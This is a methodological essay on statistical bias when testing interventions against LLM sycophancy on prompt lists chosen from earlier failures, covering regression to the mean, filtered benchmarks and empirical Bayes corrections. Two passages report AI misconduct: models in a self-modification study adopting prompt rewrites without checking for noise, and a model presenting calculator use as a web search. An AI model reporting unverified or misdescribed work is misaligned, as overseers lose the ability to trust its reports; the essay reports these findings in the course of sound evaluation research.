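Held-out draws measure the model as it was when the tester generated them. They are enough to show how large the false improvement is. They can also serve as the baseline for an intervention if only the intervention has changed since then, which is easiest to ensure when the tester runs a model with fixed weights on her own machines.

She needs fresh draws if the provider may have updated the model, or if she has changed the temperature, the length limit or the wording of a prompt. Otherwise she would count the effect of that change as an effect of the intervention.

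If the researcher changes judges, she needs new labels but not new replies, as long as she has saved the old replies. She can mix the held-out replies with the intervention replies and have the new judge label them all in random order. The old judge's labels still determine which prompts are on the list, but they no longer affect the measurement.

If she isn't sure whether the model has changed, she can rerun the 250 kept prompts once and compare the result with one held-out draw per prompt. The two rates could differ by up to 7.6 points by chance, so a close match rules out only a large change. Ruling out a small change takes more fresh replies, which would themselves give her a new baseline and make the old draws unnecessary.

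### Three rounds of fixes that do nothing

Development teams often change the system prompt, rerun the failures, cross off the prompts that now pass, then adjust the system prompt again to deal with the rest. Replaying failures is normal. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a paper on improving prompts through repeated evaluation, lists it among the ways to validate AI agents. The error comes from crossing off a prompt after a single pass.

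Suppose a team starts with the 250 failures from the example pool and makes three changes, none of which has any effect.

| Round | Prompts rerun | Still failing | Passed and called "fixed" | Failures if the team had rerun all 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| 2 | 125 | 78 | 47 | 125 |
| 3 | 78 | 55 | 23 | 125 |

After three rounds, the team has crossed off 195 of its 250 prompts and could report that it has fixed 78% of them. If it reran those 195, about 84 would fail. The prompts it crossed off later fail more often. Those from the first round, with one failure and one pass, fail 37.5% of the time, while those from the third, with three failures and one pass, fail 58% of the time.

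The share of prompts that pass also falls from round to round, from 50% to 37.5% to 30%, because each round removes more of the prompts that seldom fail and leaves a set with a higher average failure rate. The team might wrongly conclude that it solved the easy cases first and that the rest need a stronger intervention. A harmful change would also go unnoticed on the prompts already crossed off, because nobody runs them again.

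To prevent this, the team keeps every prompt on the list. In each round, it reruns the whole list with new replies from both the unmodified model and the current version, and counts only the difference in their failures as progress. In the example, both would fail about 125 prompts every time. The team can still read the current failures for ideas about what to change next.

Showing that a single prompt is fixed takes many more replies. A prompt that fails 10% of the time has a 35% chance of passing ten times in a row, and it takes 29 straight passes to rule out a failure rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence. In the tests by Broadwater and Broadwater, Qwen 2.5 7B passed all five attempts on 4,923 prompts, but then failed on at least 783 of them in the separate run of 150 attempts.

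Even if the team keeps the list intact, choosing the best of several system prompts is another form of selection. Suppose the team tries five versions, none of which has any effect, and picks the one with the fewest failures on the 250 prompts. Each version fails about 125 on average, but the best of the five will typically fail about 117 and appear to be 3 points better. Neufeld and colleagues call this the winner's curse. In their simulations with no real differences between candidates, the usual 90% confidence interval for the top scorer contained its true value less than 1% of the time. The team can avoid this by running the chosen version again and reporting only the new replies.

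If it then makes further changes because of that result, those replies have become development data too, and the next version needs new replies. Kriegeskorte and colleagues similarly allow researchers to explore one part of a brain dataset freely, provided they don't go back and forth between exploring that part and confirming with the other.

### Automated development that ignores noise

AI models can also run these cycles themselves. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompts, try each draft in test conversations, and adopt it or stop. In 18 of the 54 runs, the model was instructed to create a better version of itself.

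In those 18 runs, the models wrote 631 notes evaluating a draft, justifying the adoption of one or explaining why they were stopping. Stroganov searched all of them for language about sampling variation, repeated tests or the unreliability of a single reply, and read every match. No model treated its own test as noisy in any of the notes. The models sometimes reused a question, as Grok-4 did 37 times in later rounds, but they did so to compare versions or check earlier gains, not to see how much one version's replies varied.

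A blind comparison suggests that many of the changes they adopted made no difference. For a sample of changes, Stroganov generated new answers with the system prompts from before and after each change, and had the same model choose the better answer. A choice counted only if it stayed the same when the two answers swapped places.

| Model | Comparisons | New version better | Old version better | No consistent choice |
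|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

In one run, GPT-4o had adopted 101 successive versions. The comparison is itself noisy because it used one new answer per version, and a model's failure to find a difference between its own answers doesn't prove there was none. The search could also have missed doubts that were worded unusually. The study has only three runs per condition and did not measure sycophancy, so it doesn't show how often human teams make the same mistake. But it does show that a model running such a cycle can't be relied on to repeat its tests unless told to.

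A team can test its procedure by running it on an unchanged model. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) does this for a set of checks that a new version of an AI agent has to pass before release. The data came from a single version, split into two groups, so any reported difference was a false alarm. A check that treated every turn of a conversation as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits, because turns from the same user resemble one another. A sycophancy team could similarly run three rounds with the unmodified model in place of each new version. If the team crosses off about 195 of the 250 prompts, it knows to expect about that many "fixes" from chance alone.

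## What fresh draws do not correct

Fresh draws remove the luck from a failure-selected list, but the list still consists of prompts that one model tends to fail. A second model with different weaknesses will usually fail fewer of them, even if it is just as sycophantic in general. The same applies to an intervention that only changes which prompts the model fails, such as a new system prompt that could make it franker about the café budget but more flattering about users' poems.

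### How a second model scores on the first model's failures

A is the unmodified model, and B is either another model or A with an intervention. Each prompt has a failure rate *p*<sub>A</sub> under A and *p*<sub>B</sub> under B. The tester runs A once on every candidate prompt, keeps the prompts it fails, and runs B on those.

A prompt gets onto the list and then fails with B with probability *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>. The average of this product over the pool is μ<sub>A</sub>μ<sub>B</sub> + cov(*p*<sub>A</sub>, *p*<sub>B</sub>), where the covariance measures how far the two failure rates rise and fall together. Dividing by μ<sub>A</sub>, the share of prompts that the tester keeps, gives

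failure rate of B on A's failures = μ<sub>B</sub> + cov(*p*<sub>A</sub>, *p*<sub>B</sub>) / μ<sub>A</sub>

If both models have the same average μ, model B's failure rate on the list becomes μ + cov(*p*<sub>A</sub>, *p*<sub>B</sub>)/μ. Model A's failure rate on the list is still μ + σ²/μ, because the covariance of *p*<sub>A</sub> with itself is its variance.

Suppose that in the 1,000-prompt pool, models A and B both have an average failure rate of 25% with a standard deviation of 0.25 across prompts, and their failure rates have a correlation of 0.6. The covariance is then 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0375. If the tester keeps the prompts A failed, then on fresh draws A fails 50% of them and B fails 0.25 + 0.0375/0.25 = 40%. B appears 10 points better, although the two models fail equally often over the whole pool. If the tester had selected on B's failures instead, A would have appeared 10 points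 better.

Sampling more replies doesn't remove the 10-point gap, because it is a real difference on these prompts. With 250 prompts and one reply per arm, the 95% margin would usually be below 9 points, so the tester would find a significant difference more often than not. B could even be the worse model. If it failed 30% of the pool with the same spread and correlation, it would fail 45% of the list and still appear 5 points better than A.

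When the averages and spreads are equal and the correlation is *r*,

false advantage of B = (1 − *r*) × ρ × (1 − μ)

The false fall from luck was (1 − ρ)(1 − μ), so it shrinks as repeatability rises. The effect of model-specific weaknesses grows, because if A fails the same prompts every time, a list of its failures accurately shows where A is weak. The table gives B's false advantage in points for a pool with an average failure rate of 25%.

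| Correlation between the models' failure rates | ρ = 1/3 | ρ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 17.5 | 35 |
| 0 | 25 | 50 |

The tester can estimate the covariance by running both models once on a random sample of the pool. The covariance is the share of prompts that both models fail, minus the product of their failure rates. In the example, both models fail the same 100 of the 1,000 prompts, which gives 0.10 − 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0375.

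No source examined here reports this correlation for sycophancy. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) offers a rough comparison from a task in which 15 models estimated unfamiliar quantities. Two models' average errors on the same question correlated at 0.64 to 0.67 in calculations that limited the influence of extreme questions. These correlations are between the sizes of numerical errors, so the example's value of 0.6 is plausible but not measured for sycophancy.

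An intervention that changes little should leave the correlation close to 1, but a new model version can change much more. In Cacioli's comparison of the two Llama versions, the newer version did reliably worse on 270 questions, which offset most of its improvements on 321 others. Those improvements were mostly on questions that the older version usually got wrong. Llama 3.1 did better in economics, law and psychology and worse in physics.

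### What filtered benchmarks show

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this on language-understanding questions. They used each of 18 models in turn to filter four question sets, removing the questions that were easy for that model. To do this, they trained simple classifiers on the model's internal representation of each question and removed the questions that most of the classifiers got right. They then scored all 18 models on the remaining questions.

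Filtering made the questions harder for nearly every model, especially when the team filtered with a strong model. On MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. But filtering hurt the model used to do it most. Apart from the weakest models, which had no room to fall, nearly every model dropped several places in the ranking on questions filtered with that same model, and none rose.

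Luck in the selection is an unlikely explanation, because Phang and colleagues trained separate copies of the models for filtering and for scoring, and averaged over several runs of both. This serves the same purpose as fresh draws in a sycophancy test. Their ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filtering model, even when they ignored each model's score on the set filtered with that model. They suggest that some of this change is noise, since small differences can reorder models that all score between 35% and 45%.

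They found a similar pattern in ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to defeat a particular model. In the second and third rounds, when the writers targeted RoBERTa-Large, most models scored about as well as random guessing, and RoBERTa-Large scored markedly worse.

The filtering also favoured questions that human annotators had disagreed on. A list of sycophancy prompts may have the same problem if many of the selected replies are borderline. Fresh draws won't correct this either, since the judge may label borderline replies to the same prompt as failures every time.

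TruthfulQA, a later example, tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its creators discarded many questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, then added more questions without filtering them. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) found that two related GPT-3 models did significantly better on the unfiltered part. They attribute this partly to filtering bias and left the filtered part out of their own comparison. The gap could also mean that the filtered questions are harder for every model.

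Testers sometimes check for unfairness by running a model that played no part in the selection. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues did this for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). They kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from another company, then answered 28.9% correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. They concluded that the set is probably hard for leading models in general.

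This check can rule out a set that is hard for only one model, but not a smaller bias. In the worked example, B's failure rate rises from 25% on the pool to 40% on the list, so the list is hard for B too, but B still has a false advantage of 10 points. The definition of failure also matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave wrong answers to 36.1% of the SimpleQA questions and GPT-4o to 60.8%, largely because Claude declined to answer 35.0%. Selecting questions by wrong answers may therefore have worked against models that guess, but we can't tell by how much from scores on the selected questions alone.

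*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, reports a check with the same limitation. The benchmark keeps only harmful questions that at least two of five model families refused to answer, which might favour those families. Two of the five scored higher than three outside models, though the paper notes that both were already known for strong safety. Without scores on the discarded questions, the paper can't show how much of their lead came from the filtering.

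Some filters distort comparisons less than this. *MMGist* (2026) reduced a pool of 23,250 questions about images to 7,262 harder ones. Average scores fell by 20.3 points, but the ranking of 27 models barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98. This is reassuring for comparisons between models that are far apart, but small differences are less secure. Two models that tied at 69.6% on the full pool were 2.8 points apart on the smaller set. Most sycophancy interventions are tested for differences of a few points to a few tens of points.

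### Sampling the prompts that passed

The most direct remedy is to test some of the prompts that passed at selection as well. The tester takes a random sample of them, runs both arms on this sample and on the failures, and weights each group by its share of the pool. With *w* as the share that failed at selection,

overall failure rate = *w* × rate among the failures + (1 − *w*) × rate among the passes

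Model B's failure rate on the prompts that A passed is μ<sub>B</sub> − cov(*p*<sub>A</sub>, *p*<sub>B</sub>)/(1 − μ<sub>A</sub>), which is 0.25 − 0.0375/0.75 = 20% in the example. The table compares this false improvement with the real intervention from earlier sections, which cuts every failure rate by 40%.

| Result at selection | Share of the pool | Unmodified model | Only changes which prompts fail | Cuts every failure rate by 40% |
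|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 25% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Passed | 75% | 16.7% | 20% | 10% |
| Weighted total | 100% | 25% | 25% | 15% |

In the false case, the failure rate falls by 10 points among the prompts the model had failed and rises by 3.3 points among those it had passed. The second group is three times as large, so the total failure rate stays at 25%. The real intervention reduces the failure rate by 20 points on the list and by 10 points over the pool.

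Many of the failures on a rerun come from prompts the model passed the first time, about half in the example pool. These prompts' share of the rerun failures is (1 − ρ)(1 − μ), the same expression as the false fall. In a pool with an average failure rate (μ) of 5% and a repeatability (ρ) of 1/3, this share is 63%, so a tester who looks only at earlier failures misses most of the later ones.

Without the weights, the tester would still report a gain that doesn't exist. If she took 250 prompts from each group and averaged all the results, the unmodified model would score 33.3% and the false improvement would score 30%, an apparent gain of 3.3 points.

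With 250 prompts from each group and one reply per arm, the estimate of the real intervention's effect over the pool would be 10 ± 4.5 points. A simple random sample of 500 prompts would give ± 4.3, and the most efficient split, about 160 failures and 340 passes, would give ± 4.2. Sampling the two groups separately makes little difference to the precision of the overall effect. Its advantage is that the same test also measures the effect on the failures, using all 250 that the tester found.

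For this to work, the tester has to keep and count the prompts that passed. If she removes badly worded prompts from the failures, she should apply the same rule to the passes and recalculate the shares.

### Letting other models choose the prompts

Another possible remedy is to select prompts that a third model, C, has failed, where C isn't one of the models being compared. The failure rates of A and B on the list are then μ + cov(*p*<sub>A</sub>, *p*<sub>C</sub>)/μ<sub>C</sub> and μ + cov(*p*<sub>B</sub>, *p*<sub>C</sub>)/μ<sub>C</sub>. If all three models have the same average and spread, and A and B each correlate with C at 0.6, both fail 40% of the prompts and the false advantage disappears.

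If C resembles one of A and B more than the other, the bias returns. If C's correlation is 0.8 with A and 0.5 with B, A would score 45% and B 37.5%. This could happen if C is an earlier version of A. Choosing C from another company may not prevent it, because *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no clear difference in correlation between same-family pairs and other pairs.

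A strong third model might also share more weaknesses with the stronger of the two models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer, especially if both were accurate overall. This is only indirect evidence about lists of prompts that a model has already failed, because it concerns which wrong answer models choose rather than which questions they fail.

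Even when a fair third model, C, is used to select the prompts, they are harder than the pool as a whole. If A correlates with C at 0.6, the real intervention would lower A's failure rate on the prompts C failed from 40% to 24%. This 16-point drop lies between the 20-point drop on A's own failures and the 10-point drop over the whole pool.

The tester can also keep only prompts that fail in both arms. This treats the models alike, but it can hide a real improvement. In the earlier example, where the intervention completely fixes 40% of prompts, none of the fixed prompts get onto the list. On fresh draws, both arms would fail 62.5% of the kept prompts, so the tester would conclude that the intervention did nothing.

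Keeping prompts that fail in either arm avoids this problem. For the intervention that cuts every failure rate by 40%, the list would have about 325 prompts, with failure rates of 47% before and 28% after. But this rule can still be biased. Suppose A fails every prompt 25% of the time, while B always fails the same 250 prompts and never fails the other 750, so both fail 25% of the pool. The list would contain B's 250 failures and about 188 other prompts that A happened to fail. On a rerun, A would fail 25% of the list and B would fail 57%, because B's failures are more repeatable.

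Benchmark designers do select on several models at once. For example, the questions in Google's revision of SimpleQA were first chosen to be hard for GPT-4 and then partly filtered to be hard for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Epoch AI's page *SimpleQA Verified*. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) adjusted its 23 reasoning tasks until two reference models scored below 70% on each. The tasks were also hard for most other models. DeepSeek R1, for instance, exceeded 70% on only three. As with SimpleQA, this shows that the difficulty carries over to other models, but not that it is equal for all of them.

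Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with a varied group of models, or weighting the results from sets filtered by different models. In the worked example, averaging the scores from A's list and B's list would give both models 45%. They warn that using more models raises the cost and doesn't resolve disputed labels. They also advise against using the filtering model to measure a set's difficulty.

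All these methods depend on assumptions about how the models' weaknesses overlap. When the tester still has the passes, it is safer to weight the failures and passes by their shares of the pool, because this doesn't require those assumptions.

### A random set that nobody selects from

The simplest alternative is a random sample of prompts that the tester never filters. On that sample, the intervention in the example that only appeared to work would leave the failure rate at 25%, and the one that did work would lower it to 15%, whatever the correlation between the arms. With 250 prompts and one reply per arm, the margin of error is ±6.1 points.

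A random set needs far more prompts when failures are rare. Suppose the average failure rate is 1%, repeatability is 1/3 and the intervention again cuts every failure rate by 40%. By Miller's formula, an 80% chance of detecting the effect requires about 5,800 random prompts with one reply per arm, or about 11,600 replies. A list of earlier failures would need only 136 prompts, but the tester would have to try about 13,600 candidates to find them. The list saves effort only if she reuses it for several interventions, or if someone has already collected the failures from ordinary use.

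Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared two kinds of test set at OpenAI. The first was a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations. They removed the final reply from each, had a new model write another, and compared the rate of bad replies with the rate after the model's release. The second set was the company's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave.

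The comparison covered 13 cases in which the real rate of some kind of disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The random sample correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them. The challenging prompts did so in 7, about as often as a coin toss would. With so few cases, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time under an exact McNemar test, even if the random sample was right every time the challenging prompts were. The result is still consistent with what the covariance formula implies for prompt sets built from earlier models' failures.

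The random sample also gave some poor predictions. Its worst for GPT-5.4 was a rate 21 times too low for one behaviour, in which the model used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a search. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real product, not to the choice of conversations.

A random set also can't measure very rare behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same work, puts the limit in the company's experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages and still recommends targeted tests for anything rarer.

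Testers outside a company can use public conversations. In a related blog post, OpenAI researchers randomly sampled about 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection and had five models write new final replies. A behaviour with a true rate of 0.003% would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of that size. But only three cases would be expected, far too few to show whether an intervention had halved the rate.

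If a team adjusts the system prompt to fix failures in its random set, it needs a new random sample for the next test.

### Known hard cases and ordinary use

A test can measure an intervention's effect on known hard cases or in ordinary use. A team that has collected complaints about flattery may reasonably want to know whether those prompts now get better replies. To decide whether to release a new version, a team also needs to know whether users in general will see less sycophancy.

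| What the tester wants to know | Prompts to use | Result for the real intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model fail known hard cases less often? | Failure-selected prompts, with fresh draws in both arms | 50% to 30%, a fall of 20 points |
| Does it fail less often over the whole pool? | Failures and a sample of passes, weighted by their shares | 25% to 15%, a fall of 10 points |
| Does it fail less often in ordinary use? | A random sample of real conversations, or a weighted sample from a pool drawn that way | Depends on how often each kind of prompt occurs |

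The second and third rows differ because a candidate pool may not resemble ordinary use. If testers wrote the 1,000 prompts to provoke flattery, even the weighted total applies only to prompts of that kind.

In this example, the intervention removes 40% of failures both on the list and over the pool, although the number of points differs. A tester can carry over the percentage only if the proportional effect is the same for hard and easy prompts. Suppose an intervention works better on prompts that fail often, cutting a failure rate of 50% by 40% but a failure rate of 10% by only 8%. It would remove half the failures on the list and 40% of those in the pool.

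OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports both kinds of result for a change in how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. It gives the share of acceptable replies on deliberately difficult conversations and estimates how much unacceptable replies fell in real traffic. The table converts those shares into failure rates.

| Topic | Failure rate on the difficult set | Fall on the difficult set | Estimated fall in real traffic |
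|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the model | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The proportional fall was larger on the difficult set than in real traffic for two of the three topics, and slightly smaller for self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the difficult sets around cases its existing models weren't yet handling well, so the sets may overrepresent the old model's weaknesses. The differences could also have other explanations, since the real-traffic figures are estimates for rare conversations that are hard to detect, and the difficult sets rate replies on several safety conditions.

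Readers can easily mistake a score on questions chosen because models failed them for a measure of overall ability. The Decoder (2024), a technology news site, corrected an article that had made this mistake with low SimpleQA scores. The site explained that every SimpleQA question had drawn a wrong answer from at least one of the models used to create the set.

*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) points out that filtering on a model's failures can remove from the test set whole skills that the model has already mastered, even if the task requires them. A list of sycophancy failures, for example, might contain no prompts about medical advice because the old model was always frank about it. If the new version started telling users that their worrying symptoms were harmless, its score on the list would not change.

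## What can be recovered when the old model can no longer be run

Suppose the provider has retired the unmodified model, leaving only a log of the 250 prompts it failed, with one sycophantic reply to each. A new system gives sycophantic replies to 30% of those prompts. The tester can't sample the old model again, so she doesn't know how many of the 250 prompts it would have failed a second time. She can calculate bounds on that missing baseline, but narrowing them requires information that isn't in the log.

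### Bounds on the missing baseline

Every prompt in the log has the same record of one failure in one draw, so the log contains no information about repeatability. If the tester also knows that the pool had 1,000 prompts, she can estimate its average failure rate at 25%, give or take 2.7 points. The formula for the rerun rate, μ + ρ(1 − μ), then gives

missing baseline = 0.25 + 0.75ρ

| Repeatability (ρ) | Missing baseline | Effect if the new system fails 30% |
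|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 5 points worse |
| 0.07 | 30% | none |
| 0.2 | 40% | 10 points better |
| 1/3 | 50% | 20 points better |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 32.5 points better |
| 1 | 100% | 70 points better |

A tester who knows nothing about ρ can't tell whether the new system is better or worse. The naive comparison corresponds to the bottom row, since it assumes the old model would have failed every prompt again.

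Even a rough estimate of ρ is useful. Any value above about 0.07 means the new system is better on these prompts, and a credible range of 0.2 to 0.5 puts the improvement between 10 and 32.5 points. The tester should report the whole range, because the log contains no evidence that the middle is more likely than the ends. If the new system's score comes from one reply per prompt, it also has a margin of ± 5.7 points, which widens the range to roughly 4 to 38 points. More replies from the new system would reduce that margin but not the uncertainty in ρ.

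The formula also assumes that the old testers tried each prompt once. If they tried each one up to ten times and kept any that the model failed even once, the baseline in the example pool would be 35.6% instead of 50%, and a score of 30% would be an improvement of less than 6 points. A log that contains only failures doesn't show how many passes came before them.

### When the pool's failure rate is missing too

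Clinical studies that enrol patients for a high reading and treat all of them have the same gap, because this leaves no untreated group for comparison. Yudkin and Stratton (1996), in *How to deal with regression to the mean in intervention studies*, addressed the problem for medical researchers, and Barnett and colleagues discuss remedies in both study design and analysis.

One remedy in the analysis is to calculate how far the readings would have moved by themselves. If the population mean is μ and a group's first readings average *x*, then

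expected second reading without treatment = μ + ρ(*x* − μ)

Suppose the population averages 80 mmHg, ρ is 0.7, and the enrolled patients average 100. Without treatment, they would average 94 at the second measurement. If they average 90 after treatment, the treatment accounts for 4 of the 10 mmHg drop. The rerun formula for prompts is the same equation with *x* = 1, because every selected prompt had a first result of 1.

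This calculation needs the population mean, which researchers don't always know. Ostermann, Willich and Lüdtke (2008), in *Regression toward the mean*, suggest trying a range of reasonable values for it and checking which ones still leave a treatment effect. A tester who no longer has a record of the candidate pool's size can do the same with μ and ρ together. The table shows the improvement if the new system fails 30% of the kept prompts.

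| Pool's average failure rate (μ) | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 points worse | 25 points better |
| 25% | 10 points better | 32.5 points better |
| 40% | 22 points better | 40 points better |

If the pool's failure rate could have been as low as 10%, the direction of the effect is in doubt again.

### Where a range for ρ can come from

The best source is a pair of earlier runs of the same prompts on the old model, with no change in between. For health programmes, *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* similarly recommends using either a control group or observations from periods without any intervention. A development team may have such data by accident, for example from nightly automated tests run while the model stayed the same. These runs are suitable only if the team kept running the prompts that had passed.

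If there are no such runs, the tester can draw repeated replies from a related model, using the same prompts and judge. The new system is the obvious candidate, but the intervention may have changed its repeatability. In the example pool, cutting every failure rate by 40% also reduces the differences between prompts and lowers ρ from 0.33 to 0.18. A tester who used 0.18 for the old model would estimate the missing baseline at 38% and the improvement at 8 points, when the true improvement is 20 points.

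A value from another kind of task can be further off. The lowest repeatability that Cacioli measured on exam questions was 0.735. In the example pool, that value would give a baseline of 80% and an improvement of 50 points, two and a half times the true one. Each error of 0.1 in ρ changes the estimated effect by 7.5 points when the pool failure rate is 25%, and by 9.5 points when it is 5%. A credible range therefore has to cover the differences between the sources the tester could have used.

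### Estimating each prompt's failure rate

The old logs sometimes contain more than one reply to some prompts. Suppose they cover all 1,000 candidates once, and someone also ran a random 200 of them five times each. The tester can compare pairs of replies to those 200, as she would with a live model, to estimate how much failure rates vary from prompt to prompt. She can then combine that estimate with each prompt's own record.

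If she finds μ = 25% and ρ = 1/3, and assumes that failure rates follow a beta distribution, its two parameters are

*a* + *b* = 1/ρ − 1 = 2, *a* = 2μ = 0.5 and *b* = 1.5

A prompt that failed *u* times in *m* draws then has an expected failure rate of (*a* + *u*) / (*a* + *b* + *m*), the updating rule from the earlier table of selection rules. The same expression is a weighted average of the pool's failure rate and the prompt's own:

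expected rate = *w* × μ + (1 − *w*) × *u*/*m*, where *w* = (*a* + *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *m*)

Suppose the café prompt was one of the 200 and failed four times out of five. Its observed failure rate is 80%, and *w* is 2/7, so

expected rate = 2/7 × 25% + 5/7 × 80% = 64%

Statisticians call this shrinkage because the estimate moves from the prompt's own record towards the average of the pool. The fewer draws a prompt has, the further its estimate moves. A prompt with a single logged failure has *w* = 2/3, and its estimate moves from 100% to 50%. Individual estimates are still rough, with a standard deviation of 17 points for the café prompt and 25 points for a prompt with one logged failure.

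Here the tester includes the selection draw in the record, although she has to leave it out of an ordinary baseline. The weight on the pool's average corrects for the draw's bias, but only if *a* and *b* describe the whole pool. If she estimated them from the kept prompts alone, the resulting estimates would be too high, just as an ordinary baseline is too high when it includes the selection draw.

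Idaho National Laboratory describes the same method for estimating how often each of several plants has a failure, by fitting one beta distribution to all the plants and then updating it with each plant's record. The simplest version treats the fitted *a* and *b* as exact, which would leave out an important source of error for the tester. With 200 prompts run five times each, she would usually estimate the average baseline of the kept prompts to within about 7 points, so the improvement in the example would be 20 ± 9 points. Drawing one fresh reply per prompt from each model would have given ± 7.7 points.

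The estimate for a single prompt also depends on the shape of the distribution. In the earlier pool, where half the prompts never fail and the rest fail half the time, a prompt that failed four times out of five has a true failure rate of 50%, but the beta calculation gives 64%. After selection on one draw, the average over the kept prompts doesn't depend on the shape, so reporting that average is safer than reporting an estimate for any one prompt.

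### Road sites treated after a run of accidents

Road-safety engineers have used this kind of correction since the 1980s. They put speed cameras, signals and signs where there have been many accidents, and can't rerun the same years without them. Hauer (1990), in *Empirical Bayes Approach to the Estimation of "Unsafety"*, combines a site's own accident count *x* with the mean *E* and variance *V* of the expected counts at similar sites:

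expected accidents = α*E* + (1 − α)*x*, where α = *E* / (*E* + *V*)

The method is called empirical Bayes because *E* and *V* come from data instead of prior opinion. One of Hauer's examples is a railway crossing with two accidents in five years. Similar crossings averaged 0.12 accidents over five years, with a variance of 0.0275, which gives α = 0.81 and an expected count of 0.48. Suppose engineers then installed flashing lights and the crossing had no accidents for the next five years. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the lights would appear to have prevented two accidents, but the expected number prevented is about half an accident.

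Thorpe and Fawcett (2017), in *The Evaluation of Mobile Road Safety Cameras in North Yorkshire*, applied the method to real camera sites. Casualties fell 28%, from 46 before the cameras arrived to 33 afterwards. Thorpe and Fawcett estimated that casualties would have fallen to 41 without the cameras, with about 4.5 of that drop due to regression to the mean and about 0.5 to the general trend. The cameras therefore prevented about 8 casualties, or 20% of the 41.

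The size of the correction varies widely between studies. Fawcett and Thorpe (2013), in *Mobile safety cameras*, examined 56 sites in Northumbria. Mountain, Hirst and Maher (2004), in *Costing lives or saving lives*, studied fatal and serious accidents near 62 fixed cameras. The York and North Yorkshire Road Safety Partnership's *Road Safety Enforcement Reviews* (2025) includes a later Newcastle University evaluation of 49 North Yorkshire sites and the figures for Northumbria.

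| Study | Observed fall | Fall attributed to the cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Fawcett and Thorpe, 56 sites | 32% | 7% |
| Mountain and colleagues, 62 sites | 34% | 11% |
| Thorpe and Fawcett, 22 sites | 28% | 20% |
| York and North Yorkshire Road Safety Partnership, 49 sites | 38% | 36% |

The 11% in the second row was not statistically significant. In Northumbria, regression and trend accounted for about three quarters of the observed fall, but in the largest North Yorkshire study they accounted for less than a tenth. Some of the difference may come from how the studies chose their sites and what they compared them with. If Thorpe and Fawcett had used the Northumbria proportion, they would have estimated that their cameras prevented about 3 casualties instead of 8.

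Borrowed values also go out of date. Mountain and colleagues predicted accidents with a model built on data from 1980 to 1991, but roads had since become safer. For a camera that began operating in January 2001, they multiplied the prediction by 0.76, because the unadjusted prediction would have been too high and exaggerated the camera's effect. A pool failure rate measured on a much older chat model could cause the same error.

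Hauer hoped that engineers could eventually look up the spread between sites in a catalogue of earlier studies. In many datasets the variance was roughly proportional to the square of the mean, *V* = *E*²/*k*, so they would need to look up only *k*. The value of *k* was between 0.49 and 0.74 for railway crossings and around 2 for junctions with traffic signals. If the same relationship held for prompts, the missing baseline would be μ(1 + 1/*k*).

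In the example pool, *k* is 1, and it stays at 1 if the intervention cuts every failure rate by 40%. A tester who took *k* from the new system would then get the correct baseline of 50%, whereas taking ρ gave 38%. But if the intervention completely fixed 40% of the prompts and left the rest unchanged, *k* would fall to 0.43, and taking it from the new system would give a baseline of 83%. She can't tell which of the two values to trust without knowing how the intervention works.

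Some assumptions of the road-safety method suit chat models better than roads. Engineers have to correct for trends because traffic and driving habits change from year to year. A model with fixed weights and settings has constant failure rates, so its logs need such a correction only if the provider updated the model during collection. Engineers also have to decide which sites count as similar, which Hauer says always involves judgement. For prompts selected because the model failed them, the natural comparison group is the candidate pool they came from, if that pool was saved.

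The method also assumes that the logged replies are independent and that the beta distribution fits, and these assumptions are no safer for prompts. It corrects only for selection, not for other differences between the old and new conditions. Graham, Naik and colleagues (2019) note in *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic collisions?* that earlier camera studies had paid little formal attention to such differences. In a sycophancy test, the new system may have a different length limit or a different judge. If nobody saved the replies that passed, the tester can't have the new judge label them, so she can't find out what the pool's failure rate would have been under that judge.

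### What to keep before retiring a model

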